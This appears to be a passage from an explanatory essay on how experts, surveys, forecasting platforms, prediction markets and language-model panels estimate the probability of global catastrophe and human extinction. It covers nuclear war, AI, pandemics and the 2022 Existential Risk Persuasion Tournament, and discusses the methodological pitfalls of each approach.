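
The experts' median equals about 0.25% a year, which is within the range Hellman calculated for a Cuban crisis. Ten million deaths is only an eightieth of the threshold used in some forecasting studies, which is 10% of humanity.

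Experts' and superforecasters' probability estimates differed by a factor of five, but Williams and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the two groups' views on the strength of deterrence, the likelihood of retaliation, disarmament, or the spread of weapons through nuclear energy. Perhaps two people can both call deterrence fragile and mean very different probabilities by it.

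Participants also estimated how much six policies would reduce the risk. Williams and colleagues told them to count only the reduction a policy would cause. For example, a treaty might also be a sign that relations had improved, but participants were supposed to ignore that.

| Policy | Median reduction, experts | Median reduction, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis communications among all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% |
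| Reviews by each state of how its weapons could be used by mistake | 20% | 10% |
| Joint limits on risky AI in nuclear command systems | 20% | 7% |
| Ratification of the nuclear test ban by all nuclear-armed states | 10% | 5% |
| An end to the US president's sole authority to launch | 10% | 3% |
| A treaty to stop making material for weapons | 9% | 3% |
| All six together | 50% | 42% |

These are reductions in relative risk, so the same percentage is a much smaller absolute reduction for someone who starts from 1%. The median expert thought $500 million of funding would raise the chance of the communications network from 15% to 25%. Multiplying the medians (10% × 25% × 5%) gives about a one in 800 chance that the money prevents a catastrophe. The superforecasters' medians give about one in 8,000. Products of medians are only rough guides, but these show how two groups can have the same favourite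 policy while their estimates of its value differ tenfold.

The panel had few members from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, where several of the conflicts in question would begin. A third of the participants gave at least one answer that was incoherent or contradicted their written reasons, such as saying that the risk would fall whether or not an event occurred. Williams and colleagues dropped those answers, which made up less than 5% of the total.

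### Language models as panellists

Lorenz and Fritz tried replacing the experts with language models. In their version of Delphi, one model plays five specialists, such as an Antarctic geophysicist and an expert on past climates. Each gives an estimate with reasons, the model summarises them anonymously, and the five answer again.

Nobody can observe the true value of most quantities in a risk model, so Lorenz and Fritz tested the panels on related questions with known answers. The panels predicted an AI system's success rate on cybersecurity tests from the results of other systems. With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 as the model, the predictions were off by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other systems. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the systems and tests, the predictions lost most of their accuracy, so the panels were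 using the names as well as the pattern of numbers.

They also repeated the 2019 ice-sheet study. For 2050 on the hotter path, both models' medians were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human median. For 2300, GPT-5.1's median was still about half the human one, but Claude Opus 4.1's was close to it and 2.6 times GPT-5.1's. The original study came out before the models' training ended, so its results may have been in their training data. After Lorenz and Fritz added newer ice-sheet observations, GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11–28%. Reconvening 22 specialists to make the same update would have taken months.

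None of this shows that the method works for rare catastrophes. The questions with known answers concerned ordinary success rates, for which there were many similar cases to compare. The panels answered these questions in a single round, so the Delphi feedback wasn't tested. The models' answers differed most from the humans' answers, and from each other, on questions about distant dates and open-ended quantities, and an estimate of existential risk would be that kind of question. Agreement with experts is also weak evidence, because a model trained on the experts' publications may repeat their mistakes.

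A panel of characters played by one model is also less diverse than it looks. In a study of ransomware, the estimates of five such characters differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 after feedback. When different models played the same character, their estimates differed by 4.8 points in the first round and 4.4 after feedback. Agreement among the five characters is therefore closer to one expert's opinion than to agreement among five experts. Lorenz and Fritz recommend treating disagreement between models as a better sign of uncertainty than disagreement between characters.

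## What do large opinion surveys measure?

Structured elicitation takes hours of each expert's time. A survey skips the discussion and the second round of answers, so it can reach thousands of people, who may spend only 15 minutes on it. The result shows how a particular group answered a particular question, and small changes to the question can change the answers a lot.

The 2008 survey with the 19% median was one of the earliest and least formal. Participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks gave their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100, and *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported the medians.

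| Hazard | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
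| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| **Any cause** | | | **19%** |

For natural pandemics, the median estimate falls from 60% for a million deaths to 0.05% for human extinction. For AI, it only halves over the same range, and it is the same for a billion deaths as for extinction. Many respondents seem to have thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would kill everyone else too.

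Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers not to take the results too seriously. They excluded blank answers, but some people may have left a row blank because they thought the chance was zero. If a third of the participants did that, the correct median for the row would be the reported 25th percentile. They also suspected that the answers were affected by the unpacking effect and the availability heuristic (judging an event likelier because examples come easily to mind). A conference about catastrophes gives participants many such examples. The text doesn't give the number of respondents, though an appendix plots their individual answers.

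### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey, it contacted around 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 (15%) answered. Its main question about catastrophe had three versions, which were assigned at random and are listed in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. All three ask for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The first covers any such outcome caused by future AI advances, the second only an outcome caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI, and the third an outcome within the next 100 years.

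The first version got 1,321 answers, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% (Kestin and Soares, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). For the mean to be that high, the more worried half of respondents must have averaged at least 27%. The answers ranged from 0% to 100% (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026).

The second version had a median of 10%, compared with 5% for the first. This is odd, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome in the first version. The third version, which set a limit of 100 years, had the same median as the first, which had no time limit. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

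None of these figures is the probability of extinction alone. AI Impacts acknowledges that it doesn't know how much of the 5% is for extinction rather than disempowerment, and some respondents wrote that they had other outcomes in mind.

Since 85% of the researchers didn't answer, those who did may not be typical. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that many unworried researchers had never opened the survey. Katja Grace, who leads the project, replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of people who answered anything reached the last page. People who had barely thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence that people devoted to the subject did not push the median up. It is weaker evidence about researchers who ignore such surveys because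 they find the subject silly, since they would be missing from every subgroup.

The newest edition, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026 but uses answers from December 2024. The response rate fell to 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results. On the first version of the question, the median was now 10% and the mean 18.3%. With all three versions pooled, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts samples from.

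The median doubled while the mean rose by only two percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few change their minds. In the pooled answers, if two in every hundred respondents had said 5% instead of 10%, the median would have dropped below 10%, probably to 5%. Different people also answer each time, which may explain some of the change.

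Grace thinks AI researchers' guesses about extinction matter partly because people used to say that nobody working on AI was worried about it, though she doesn't claim that researchers can forecast it. The surveys show that what people said was false, and a median of 5% shows this about as well as a median of 10%.

### Separate answers for separate futures

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people repeatedly in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), so it can distinguish changes in opinion from changes in who responds. The panel began in 2025 with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 twice, nine months apart. On a ten-level scale, the experts' average rose from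 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

The ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about global catastrophe, again with the threshold of 10% of humanity dying within five years. Participants answered once for a world where AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant to human workers, and once for a world where, by 2030, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the experts' median answers.

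| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid case, the median for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15%.

A conditional question like this is more informative than a question about overall risk, because a single overall number combines beliefs about how fast AI will progress with beliefs about how dangerous it would be at that speed. The following example assumes, for simplicity, that slow and rapid progress are the only two possible futures. Ann accepts the experts' risk estimates of 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress, and thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance, so her overall risk is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10%, or 2.8%. Bob accepts the same two estimates but gives rapid progress a 70% chance, so his overall risk is 7.6%. Carla, like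 Ann, gives rapid progress a 10% chance, but she puts the risk at 7% in the slow case and 13% in the rapid one, so her overall risk is also 7.6%.

If a survey collected only total probabilities, Bob and Carla would appear to agree, and Ann would appear more optimistic. But Ann and Bob would agree completely once they saw how fast AI had progressed by 2030, while Carla would still disagree with both.

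The gap between 2% and 10% doesn't isolate the effect of rapid progress. Forecasters who imagine rapid progress may also imagine weak regulation or an arms race, which may account for some of the extra risk. The institute says only that its scenarios partially identify the added risk.

Readers also tend to overlook that a forecast is conditional. In the eighth wave, the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. (The institute defined this as an affordable system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on nearly all non-physical work.) If that happens, the median year is 2050. The institute says in a heading that experts expect it by 2050, but 80% × 50% gives only about a 40% chance by then. The overall chance would reach 50% some years later, around 2057 if we interpolate between the published percentiles.

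### Wording and format

The panel's first report contained a more serious error. The institute had asked what share of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid progress. The average expert's answer was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

A predicted share of votes is not a probability. One expert might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid anyway. Another might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone on the panel would call it rapid, and expect nobody to call it rapid otherwise. If he reports the probability-weighted average of those two outcomes, both experts answer 23%, even though she thinks rapid progress is impossible and he gives it a 23% chance. The institute corrected its wording after readers objected.

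Survey questions that look nearly equivalent sometimes get very different answers. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. They gave the same odds for the automation of every occupation by 2098. The 56-year gap is hard to explain, since machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, and Portfolio reports that AI Impacts can't fully explain it either.

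Researchers' views also look very different when they answer in their own words. Portfolio cites another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This is compatible with the probability estimates, because someone can worry most about misinformation and still put the chance of extinction at 10%.

Format matters most when the probabilities might be tiny. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes an experiment in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Several hundred members of the public gave median estimates of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The researchers then showed the same people a list of known low probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked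 them to answer in the form "1 in X". The medians fell by a factor of more than 500,000, to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

The lower numbers aren't necessarily better. When the researchers removed the smallest probabilities from the list, they found that several people were choosing whichever was the lowest. Perhaps those people had no number in mind and only meant "very unlikely". The same may be true of some people who answer in percentages. Karger mentions Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who described herself as an optimist about AI and then put the chance that it would cause extinction at about 15%.

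AI Impacts doubts that this undermines its own results. Someone who believes in a one in a million chance would presumably type 0% or 1%, not 5%, and researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher answers than the rest. The first argument is weaker than the second, because Karger's respondents also began with 2% and 5% and still moved to one in many millions. But AI researchers are more used to numbers than the general public, and nobody had tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters when Karger gave the interview.

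Researchers can test question formats by asking about small risks with known frequencies, such as deaths from bee stings. Karger said early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produce more accurate answers.

Fixed answer bands create a different problem, because they can influence people's answers and hide large differences between them. Kestin and Soares adapted the AI Impacts question for the audience of a talk on extinction from AI, offering seven bands from "under 5%" to "above 95%" and telling people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer before the talk was in the 40–60% band. This can't be compared directly with the researchers' 5%, because the audience had chosen to attend, the question had an extra assumption, and the bands may have led people to think that middling answers were normal. The lowest band also includes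 both 4% and one in a million, so it hides the distinction that Karger's experiment was about.

### Combining the answers

Researchers must choose how to summarise the answers. Suppose five people put the risk of some catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 50%. The median is 2% and the mean is 12.6%. A third option is the geometric mean of odds, where a probability p has odds of p/(1 − p). The five answers become odds of about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0204, 0.111 and 1. The fifth root of their product is 0.0297, which converts back to a probability of 2.9%.

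The three methods react very differently when one person changes her answer.

| | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 2% | 12.6% | 2.9% |
| The 50% becomes 90% | 2% | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| The 0.1% becomes one in a million | 2% | 12.6% | 0.7% |

The median is useful in a survey of thousands of strangers because a few careless or extreme answers can't move it far. But it leaves out information, since the two highest answers could both rise to 99% without changing it.

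The mean makes sense for someone who thinks each of the five respondents is equally likely to have the right number. For her, there is a one in five chance that the risk is 50%, which is enough to justify expensive precautions even though the other four gave much lower answers. But, as with the supervolcano estimates, the highest answer contributes 10 of the mean's 12.6 percentage points, so the mean is nearly worthless if that respondent misread the question.

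With the geometric mean of odds, a disagreement between 0.1% and 1% matters about as much as one between 1% and 10%, so very low answers count too. This method also gives the same result whether people combine their answers before or after taking new evidence into account. Suppose all five learn something that is three times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The geometric method gives 8.2% in either order, while the arithmetic mean gives 30% if they combine first and 22% if they update first.

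But a single answer of 0% makes the geometric result 0%, and a single answer of 100% makes it 100%. The 2023 AI Impacts answers included both, so anyone applying the method to them would first have to decide how to handle those respondents. The method also gives great influence to very small numbers, which Karger's experiment suggests people handle badly. All three methods count every respondent equally, whereas Cooke's method weights them by performance.

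The median describes typical opinion, but the mean is a better guide to how much to spend on prevention, provided someone has checked that the high answers are serious. In 2023, the AI researchers' median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%.

The medians for separate hazards need not add up to the median for the total risk, just as the medians for the steps of a chain need not multiply to the median for the whole chain. Suppose one person gives AI a 10% chance of causing extinction, a second gives a pandemic 10%, a third gives nuclear war 10%, and each gives the other two hazards zero. The median for every hazard is zero, yet all three people put the total at 10%. The sum of the medians can also be too high. If each person instead splits the 10% equally between two of the hazards, and each leaves out a different one, every hazard has a median of 5% and the medians add up to 15%, although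 everyone still puts the total at 10%. Means don't have this problem, because the mean of the totals always equals the sum of the means.

In the 2008 survey, the median estimates of extinction risk from eight specific causes add up to 17.6%, close to the 19% for extinction from any cause. The match is partly luck, since the sum counts nuclear wars twice, once separately and once under "all wars", and leaves out hazards that respondents suggested, such as climate change and asteroids.

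For the same reason, subtracting LEAP's 10% for AI from its 15% for any cause doesn't give the median expert's estimate of the risk from everything else. To find AI's share, the Forecasting Research Institute divided each respondent's estimate of the risk from AI by their estimate of the total risk, then took the median of the results. The median share was 67% if progress is rapid and roughly 30% if it is slow.

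## How can forecasts be rewarded if nobody could check them?

A survey respondent loses nothing by giving a careless answer. Forecasting platforms and prediction markets try to fix this by rewarding accuracy with points, prizes or trading profits. For existential catastrophe, these rewards fail in two ways.

Suppose a platform asks forecasters for the probability of human extinction before 2100 and promises to pay each of them $100 × (1 − Brier score) in 2100. One forecaster believes the risk is 10%.

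| She reports | Payment if humanity survives | Payment if it doesn't | Average payment | Average she could spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $99 | $19 | $91 | $89.10 |
| 0% | $100 | $0 | $90 | $90 |

On paper, honesty earns her a dollar more, as it should under a proper scoring rule. But she can't collect the $19, so in practice she does better by reporting zero, whatever she believes.

The other problem is the long wait for payment. At 5% interest, $100 paid in 2100 is worth about $2.70 in 2026, so the dollar she would gain on paper is worth less than three cents. A question about a disaster with survivors mostly avoids the first problem but doesn't shorten the wait.

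### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can sign up and forecast. It runs some contests with cash prizes, but its questions about catastrophe rely on people answering in good faith. The best known is *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017). In October 2025, it had about 1,800 forecasters and a community forecast of 1%. The forecast was also 1% in January 2025, with a range of 0.1% to 8%.

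A user who only wanted points would enter the lowest number allowed, so nobody can tell how much of that 1% is sincere. The site's rules may also have affected the figure. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) noted that Metaculus didn't accept probabilities below 1% at the time. Another platform, Good Judgment Open, asked in 2022 whether climate change would be a cause of human extinction by 2100 and told users it would not score their answers.

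The "Ragnarök" series on Metaculus has separate questions on whether there will be a global catastrophe, what would cause it, and whether it would kill at least 95% of humanity. The user Tamay (2018) wrote the opening question, which uses the familiar threshold of a 10% fall in population within five years.

| Question | Community forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Will the population fall by at least 10% within five years, by 2100? | 33% | October 2025 |
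| If there is a global catastrophe, will AI be the cause? | 27% | October 2025 |
| If AI causes a catastrophe, will at least 95% die? | 22% | August 2025 |
| If a climate disaster occurs, will at least 95% die? | 1% | August 2025 |
| If some "other risk" causes a catastrophe, will at least 95% die? | 23.9% | August 2025 |

Multiplying the first three rows gives about a 2% chance that AI kills at least 95% of humanity by 2100. This doesn't contradict the 1% for extinction, since 5% of humanity is still about 400 million people. The 1% is harder to reconcile with a question by lbiii (2024), which gives a 2% chance that AI will reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100. If both figures are right, some people must still be alive at the end of the century in at least half of the cases where that happens. But the site shows whole percentages here, so the difference could be mostly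 rounding. Different people also answer each question, as a commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* points out.

Some of the answers are unstable. At the end of 2024, 241 Metaculus forecasters gave 45% on the question about an AI catastrophe killing at least 95% of people. By the following August, the figure had fallen to 22%. No AI catastrophe had happened in between, so either different people were answering or they had changed their minds about something nobody has observed. Using 45% would have doubled the product above. Other questions attract very few forecasters. In December 2024, only 30 had answered whether a catastrophe would come from "other risks".

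### Betting real money

Real-money markets are worse suited to long-range questions, although they seem to offer a stronger incentive. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if humanity is extinct by 2100 trades at 10 cents, and a trader thinks the true risk is 1%. She can bet against extinction by paying 90 cents now for $1 in 2100. Even if she is certain to win, she earns 11% over 74 years, or about 0.14% a year. A savings account would pay more, so she doesn't bet, and the price stays too high.

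An exchange could pay interest on traders' stakes to compensate them for the long wait, but this would worsen the problem that nobody could collect winnings after extinction. Even traders who thought the risk was 50% would happily bet against extinction, since they wouldn't expect to be around to lose. The price of a bet on extinction would fall towards zero whatever traders believed.

People may still buy the extinction contract because they hope to sell it at a higher price after a frightening news story. Their profit then depends on the mood of other traders rather than on the risk.

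Play-money markets have a similar problem. In an extinction market on Manifold, one user pointed out that humanity would count as extinct if everybody uploaded their mind to a computer, because the rules specify biological humans. In that case, people who had bet on extinction could still collect their winnings.

Another market, Manifold's *If humanity survives this century, what beta will we retroactively assign to our survival*, tries to fix the incentive. In 2100, a panel of experts is to estimate how likely humanity's survival was as of the start of 2024, and traders bet on that estimate. Only survivors can be paid, but traders no longer win automatically by forecasting a 100% chance of survival. They still have to wait until 2100, and the panel will make its estimate knowing that humanity survived.

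### Asking about something sooner

Traders can instead bet on a precursor, such as a nuclear attack that would be terrible but leave most of them alive. In October 2022, contracts on Russia using a nuclear weapon offensively that year traded at 6 cents on the dollar on Polymarket, a real-money exchange, according to a commenter on Samotsvety's forecast. Traders would know the answer within three months. Markets on near misses, such as serious false alarms, would work the same way.

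But forecasts of the step from precursor to catastrophe still go unrewarded, and people often disagree most about that step. When Samotsvety asked seven forecasters that month whether a nuclear attack on Ukraine would lead to nuclear conflict elsewhere within a month, their answers ranged from 0.001% to 30%, a factor of 30,000. Answers on whether Russia would attack Ukraine with a nuclear weapon in the next month varied by a factor of 270.

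In a conditional market, traders bet on what will happen if a policy is adopted, and all bets are cancelled if it isn't. The resulting forecasts may not show which policies reduce risk. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) makes this objection using the example of mask mandates, and Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* discusses it. Governments are more likely to require masks when an outbreak is bad, so a market might predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, even if every trader thinks masks save lives.

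An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose a severe outbreak and a mild one are equally likely, and a mandate would cut deaths from 400,000 to 350,000 in the severe case and from 100,000 to 90,000 in the mild one. If governments impose mandates in 90% of severe outbreaks and 10% of mild ones, the market's forecast should be 324,000 deaths with a mandate and 130,000 without. The mandate would appear to cause 194,000 deaths, even though it reduces deaths in both cases. A market on whether a nuclear treaty reduces the risk of war could mislead in the same way.

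Another option is to ask forecasters to predict what probability forecasters will give in five years. A consistent forecaster can't expect her own view to move in a particular direction. If she sees a 25% chance that she will then put the risk at 25%, and a 75% chance that she will put it at 5%, her estimate today should be 10%. If she expects the future forecasters to reason as she would, a payment based on their answer rewards her for saying 10% now. But those forecasters will have no better way of checking the answer, and may have poor incentives themselves.

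*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) favours groups of early-warning questions that resolve within a few years. Each question should be closely related to the long-run danger but not to the others in the group, so that it adds new information.

Short-range questions that can test long-range forecasts are hard to find. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, people who were worried about a hazard often gave the same answers to the short-range questions as people who weren't. Morris, writing with the institute, concludes that if both sides expect the same events by 2030, what happens by then won't show who is right about 2100.

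### Samotsvety's forecasts for London

Forecasters sometimes make an estimate because someone has to act on it. In March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, the forecasting group Samotsvety wanted to know whether people should leave London and other large cities. The group had won the first two seasons of the CSET-Foretell competition. Five of its members and three other experienced forecasters estimated the risk of dying in a nuclear explosion in London within a month.

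| Step, given the earlier ones | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Nuclear warfare between NATO and Russia in the next month | 0.067% |
| A nuclear weapon hits London | 18% |
| A well-informed resident hasn't managed to leave | 25% |
| The explosion kills that person | 78% |
| **All four** | **0.0024%** |

This is 24 micromorts, or a 24-in-a-million chance of death. Someone with 50 years left to live would lose about ten hours on average, so Samotsvety didn't recommend leaving.

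Samotsvety dropped the highest and lowest of its eight answers and combined the rest using the geometric mean of odds. The remaining six ranged from 7 to 61 micromorts. All eight ranged from 0.0001 to 112.5, and their combined estimate was only 3.1, because the geometric mean is so sensitive to very small numbers. Dropping the two answers therefore raised the result almost eightfold. A nuclear expert who reviewed the forecast put the risk about ten times higher than Samotsvety did, partly because he doubted that people would get out in time.

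Samotsvety repeated the exercise in October with seven forecasters. They put the chance of Russia using a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year at 16%, with individual answers between 0.5% and 42%. Multiplying their probabilities for each step gave about a 0.02% chance of a nuclear weapon hitting London over the following one to three months. Asked directly about London in October alone, they gave 0.066%, more than three times as high for a shorter period. Part of the gap may exist because the multiplied estimate covered only wars that began with a nuclear attack on Ukraine. One forecaster thought most of the risk came from accidental launches after false alarms.

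Samotsvety published every individual answer and most of the reasoning, so readers can look for the causes of such gaps. The day after publication, it also corrected an error in how it had combined the answers. No nuclear weapon hit London, but this is hardly evidence for the forecast, since an estimate a hundred times higher would also have led us to expect no strike.

### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring lets an organiser pay forecasters within days, even for a question about 2100. The organiser divides people with strong forecasting records into two teams that can't communicate. Each person makes a forecast, and her prize depends on how close it is to the other team's median.

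Rewarding a forecaster for predicting another team's answer is supposed to encourage honesty because she doesn't know what that team will say. If she expects its members to be skilled and to work hard at finding the truth, her best guess at their answer is her own best estimate of the truth. More research should then bring her closer to both the truth and their answer.

Karger and colleagues admit that other outcomes are stable too. In their example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and win only if all three agree. They could do no work and all say zero, do a quick search and all say 100 million, or build a serious model and all say 500 million. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, and expect careful work to lead all three to the same number, their best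 choice is to do the work too.

Karger and colleagues consider four ways the method could go wrong:

- A forecaster may think the other team is biased and copy the bias.
- She may ignore something she knows because the other team probably doesn't know it.
- Everyone may be lazy.
- Friends on opposite teams may agree on their answers in advance.

They recommend large, anonymous teams of people who care about their reputations. For example, if each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that the whole team misses it is about 0.5%.

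In June 2021 they tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online. The participants answered ten questions about the end of that month, on subjects such as Covid cases, oil prices and the temperature in New York. They were randomly assigned to three groups, each with five $100 prizes. A separate panel of 17 superforecasters answered the same questions. In the table, zero is the control group's average error and lower scores are better.

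| Group | Who won the prizes | Number | Median error score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | People drawn at random | 433 | −0.34 |
| Ordinary scoring | Those closest to what happened | 423 | −0.53 |
| Reciprocal scoring | Those closest to the superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 |
| Superforecasters | Those closest to what happened | 17 | −0.87 |

Reciprocal scoring worked about as well as ordinary scoring and clearly better than no incentive. It did slightly worse than ordinary scoring on a second measure, which used people's full ranges instead of only their middle estimates.

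This is encouraging, but the superforecasters in the experiment were competing for prizes based on the actual outcomes, so the reciprocal group was predicting a panel that was itself trying to predict reality. On a question about extinction, both teams would be predicting each other, and neither would ever win a prize based on the actual outcome.

The second study was closer to that situation. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid, and how much each of 13 policies or combinations of policies would reduce that number. Each person's bonus depended on the other team's median. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020 (1 would be perfect agreement).

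Their combined forecasts of total deaths were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, but almost 379,000 people died. The median for 2021 was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The policy rankings matched later research better. For example, that research also found that banning large gatherings had little effect. But it gave weaker support to stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy.

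Two teams can agree closely and still be wrong. If both rely on the same mistaken assumption, reciprocal scoring rewards them for it and penalises anyone who corrects for it. Say the prize is $100 minus one dollar for each squared percentage point of distance from the other team's median. A forecaster who thinks the risk of a catastrophe is 10%, but expects the other team to say 1%, would expect to win $19 by reporting 10% and $100 by reporting 1%. The formal argument for the method excludes this case by assuming that each person's information is independent and correct on average. That assumption is doubtful for existential risk, where many people have read the same few books and seen the same well-known estimates.

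Of the 19 participants who completed a survey afterwards, seven said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though the average difference was only about 15%.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock accept that agreement is a weaker standard than accuracy. They suggest asking both reciprocal and checkable questions about the same subject, and trusting the reciprocal scores only where they predict accuracy on the checkable questions. The institute used reciprocal scoring for the long-range questions in its 2022 tournament.

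### AI forecasters

AI systems can answer thousands of forecasting questions cheaply, and their forecasts are improving. The institute's ForecastBench compares them with a group of superforecasters who answered questions in 2024. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected an AI system to outperform that group by 2028, and the median expert expected this by 2030.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that the superforecasters were still ahead, and almost 50% more accurate than the best AI system on the benchmark's "market questions". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a reason to emphasise their lead, but it also quotes participants who doubted that an AI victory would mean much. Many of the questions concern weather, sport and finance, where access to data matters more than judgement.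 The AI systems answer different questions from those the superforecasters answered in 2024, so the comparison needs a statistical adjustment for difficulty. And with several systems tested every two weeks, one could eventually overtake the superforecasters by luck.

Most of the questions resolved so far were short-range, and the longer-range ones were still open. Developers can use thousands of past questions about share prices to correct a forecasting system, but they have no outcomes to correct its forecasts of extinction with. Even if the system beat every superforecaster on next month's events, that would be little evidence that it can forecast events in 2100.

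## Why did superforecasters and experts disagree in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which superforecasters and experts debated the chance of human extinction and could earn money for persuasive arguments. After four months of discussion, the experts' median estimate was still six times the superforecasters'.

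The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks and 9 in climate, and the other 15 studied long-run dangers in general. Rose Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, swaps the two totals, but her table lists 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, more than the 80 her totals allow.

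### Four months of argument

According to the recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the questions would cover the next three years, the next ten, and 30 years or more ahead. Participants first answered alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and answered again after a discussion. In the third stage, each team of superforecasters merged with a team of experts, and in the fourth, they also debated other teams' arguments. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

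The institute paid participants for accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2030. For later dates, it used reciprocal scoring, which paid them for accurately predicting what other experts and superforecasters would say. It also gave prizes for written arguments, to encourage participants to improve one another's forecasts.

The table shows median forecasts for 2100. Catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means a population below 5,000. Some cells are empty because Hadshar breaks down the superforecasters' answers by hazard but gives the experts' only for AI.

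| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | | 0.01% | |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | | 0.0018% | |
| Causes other than humans | 0.05% | | 0.0043% | |
| **Any cause** | **9%** | **20%** | **1%** | **6%** |

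The two rows on pathogens come from a survey after the tournament. The institute's funders worried that a long debate about engineered diseases might give somebody dangerous ideas, so participants answered those questions once, without discussing them.

Ord's estimate of one in six is about 16 times the superforecasters' total for extinction and nearly three times the experts'. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* makes the same comparison. Some of the difference comes from what the estimates cover, because Ord's also includes permanent collapse and dystopia and runs to 2120.

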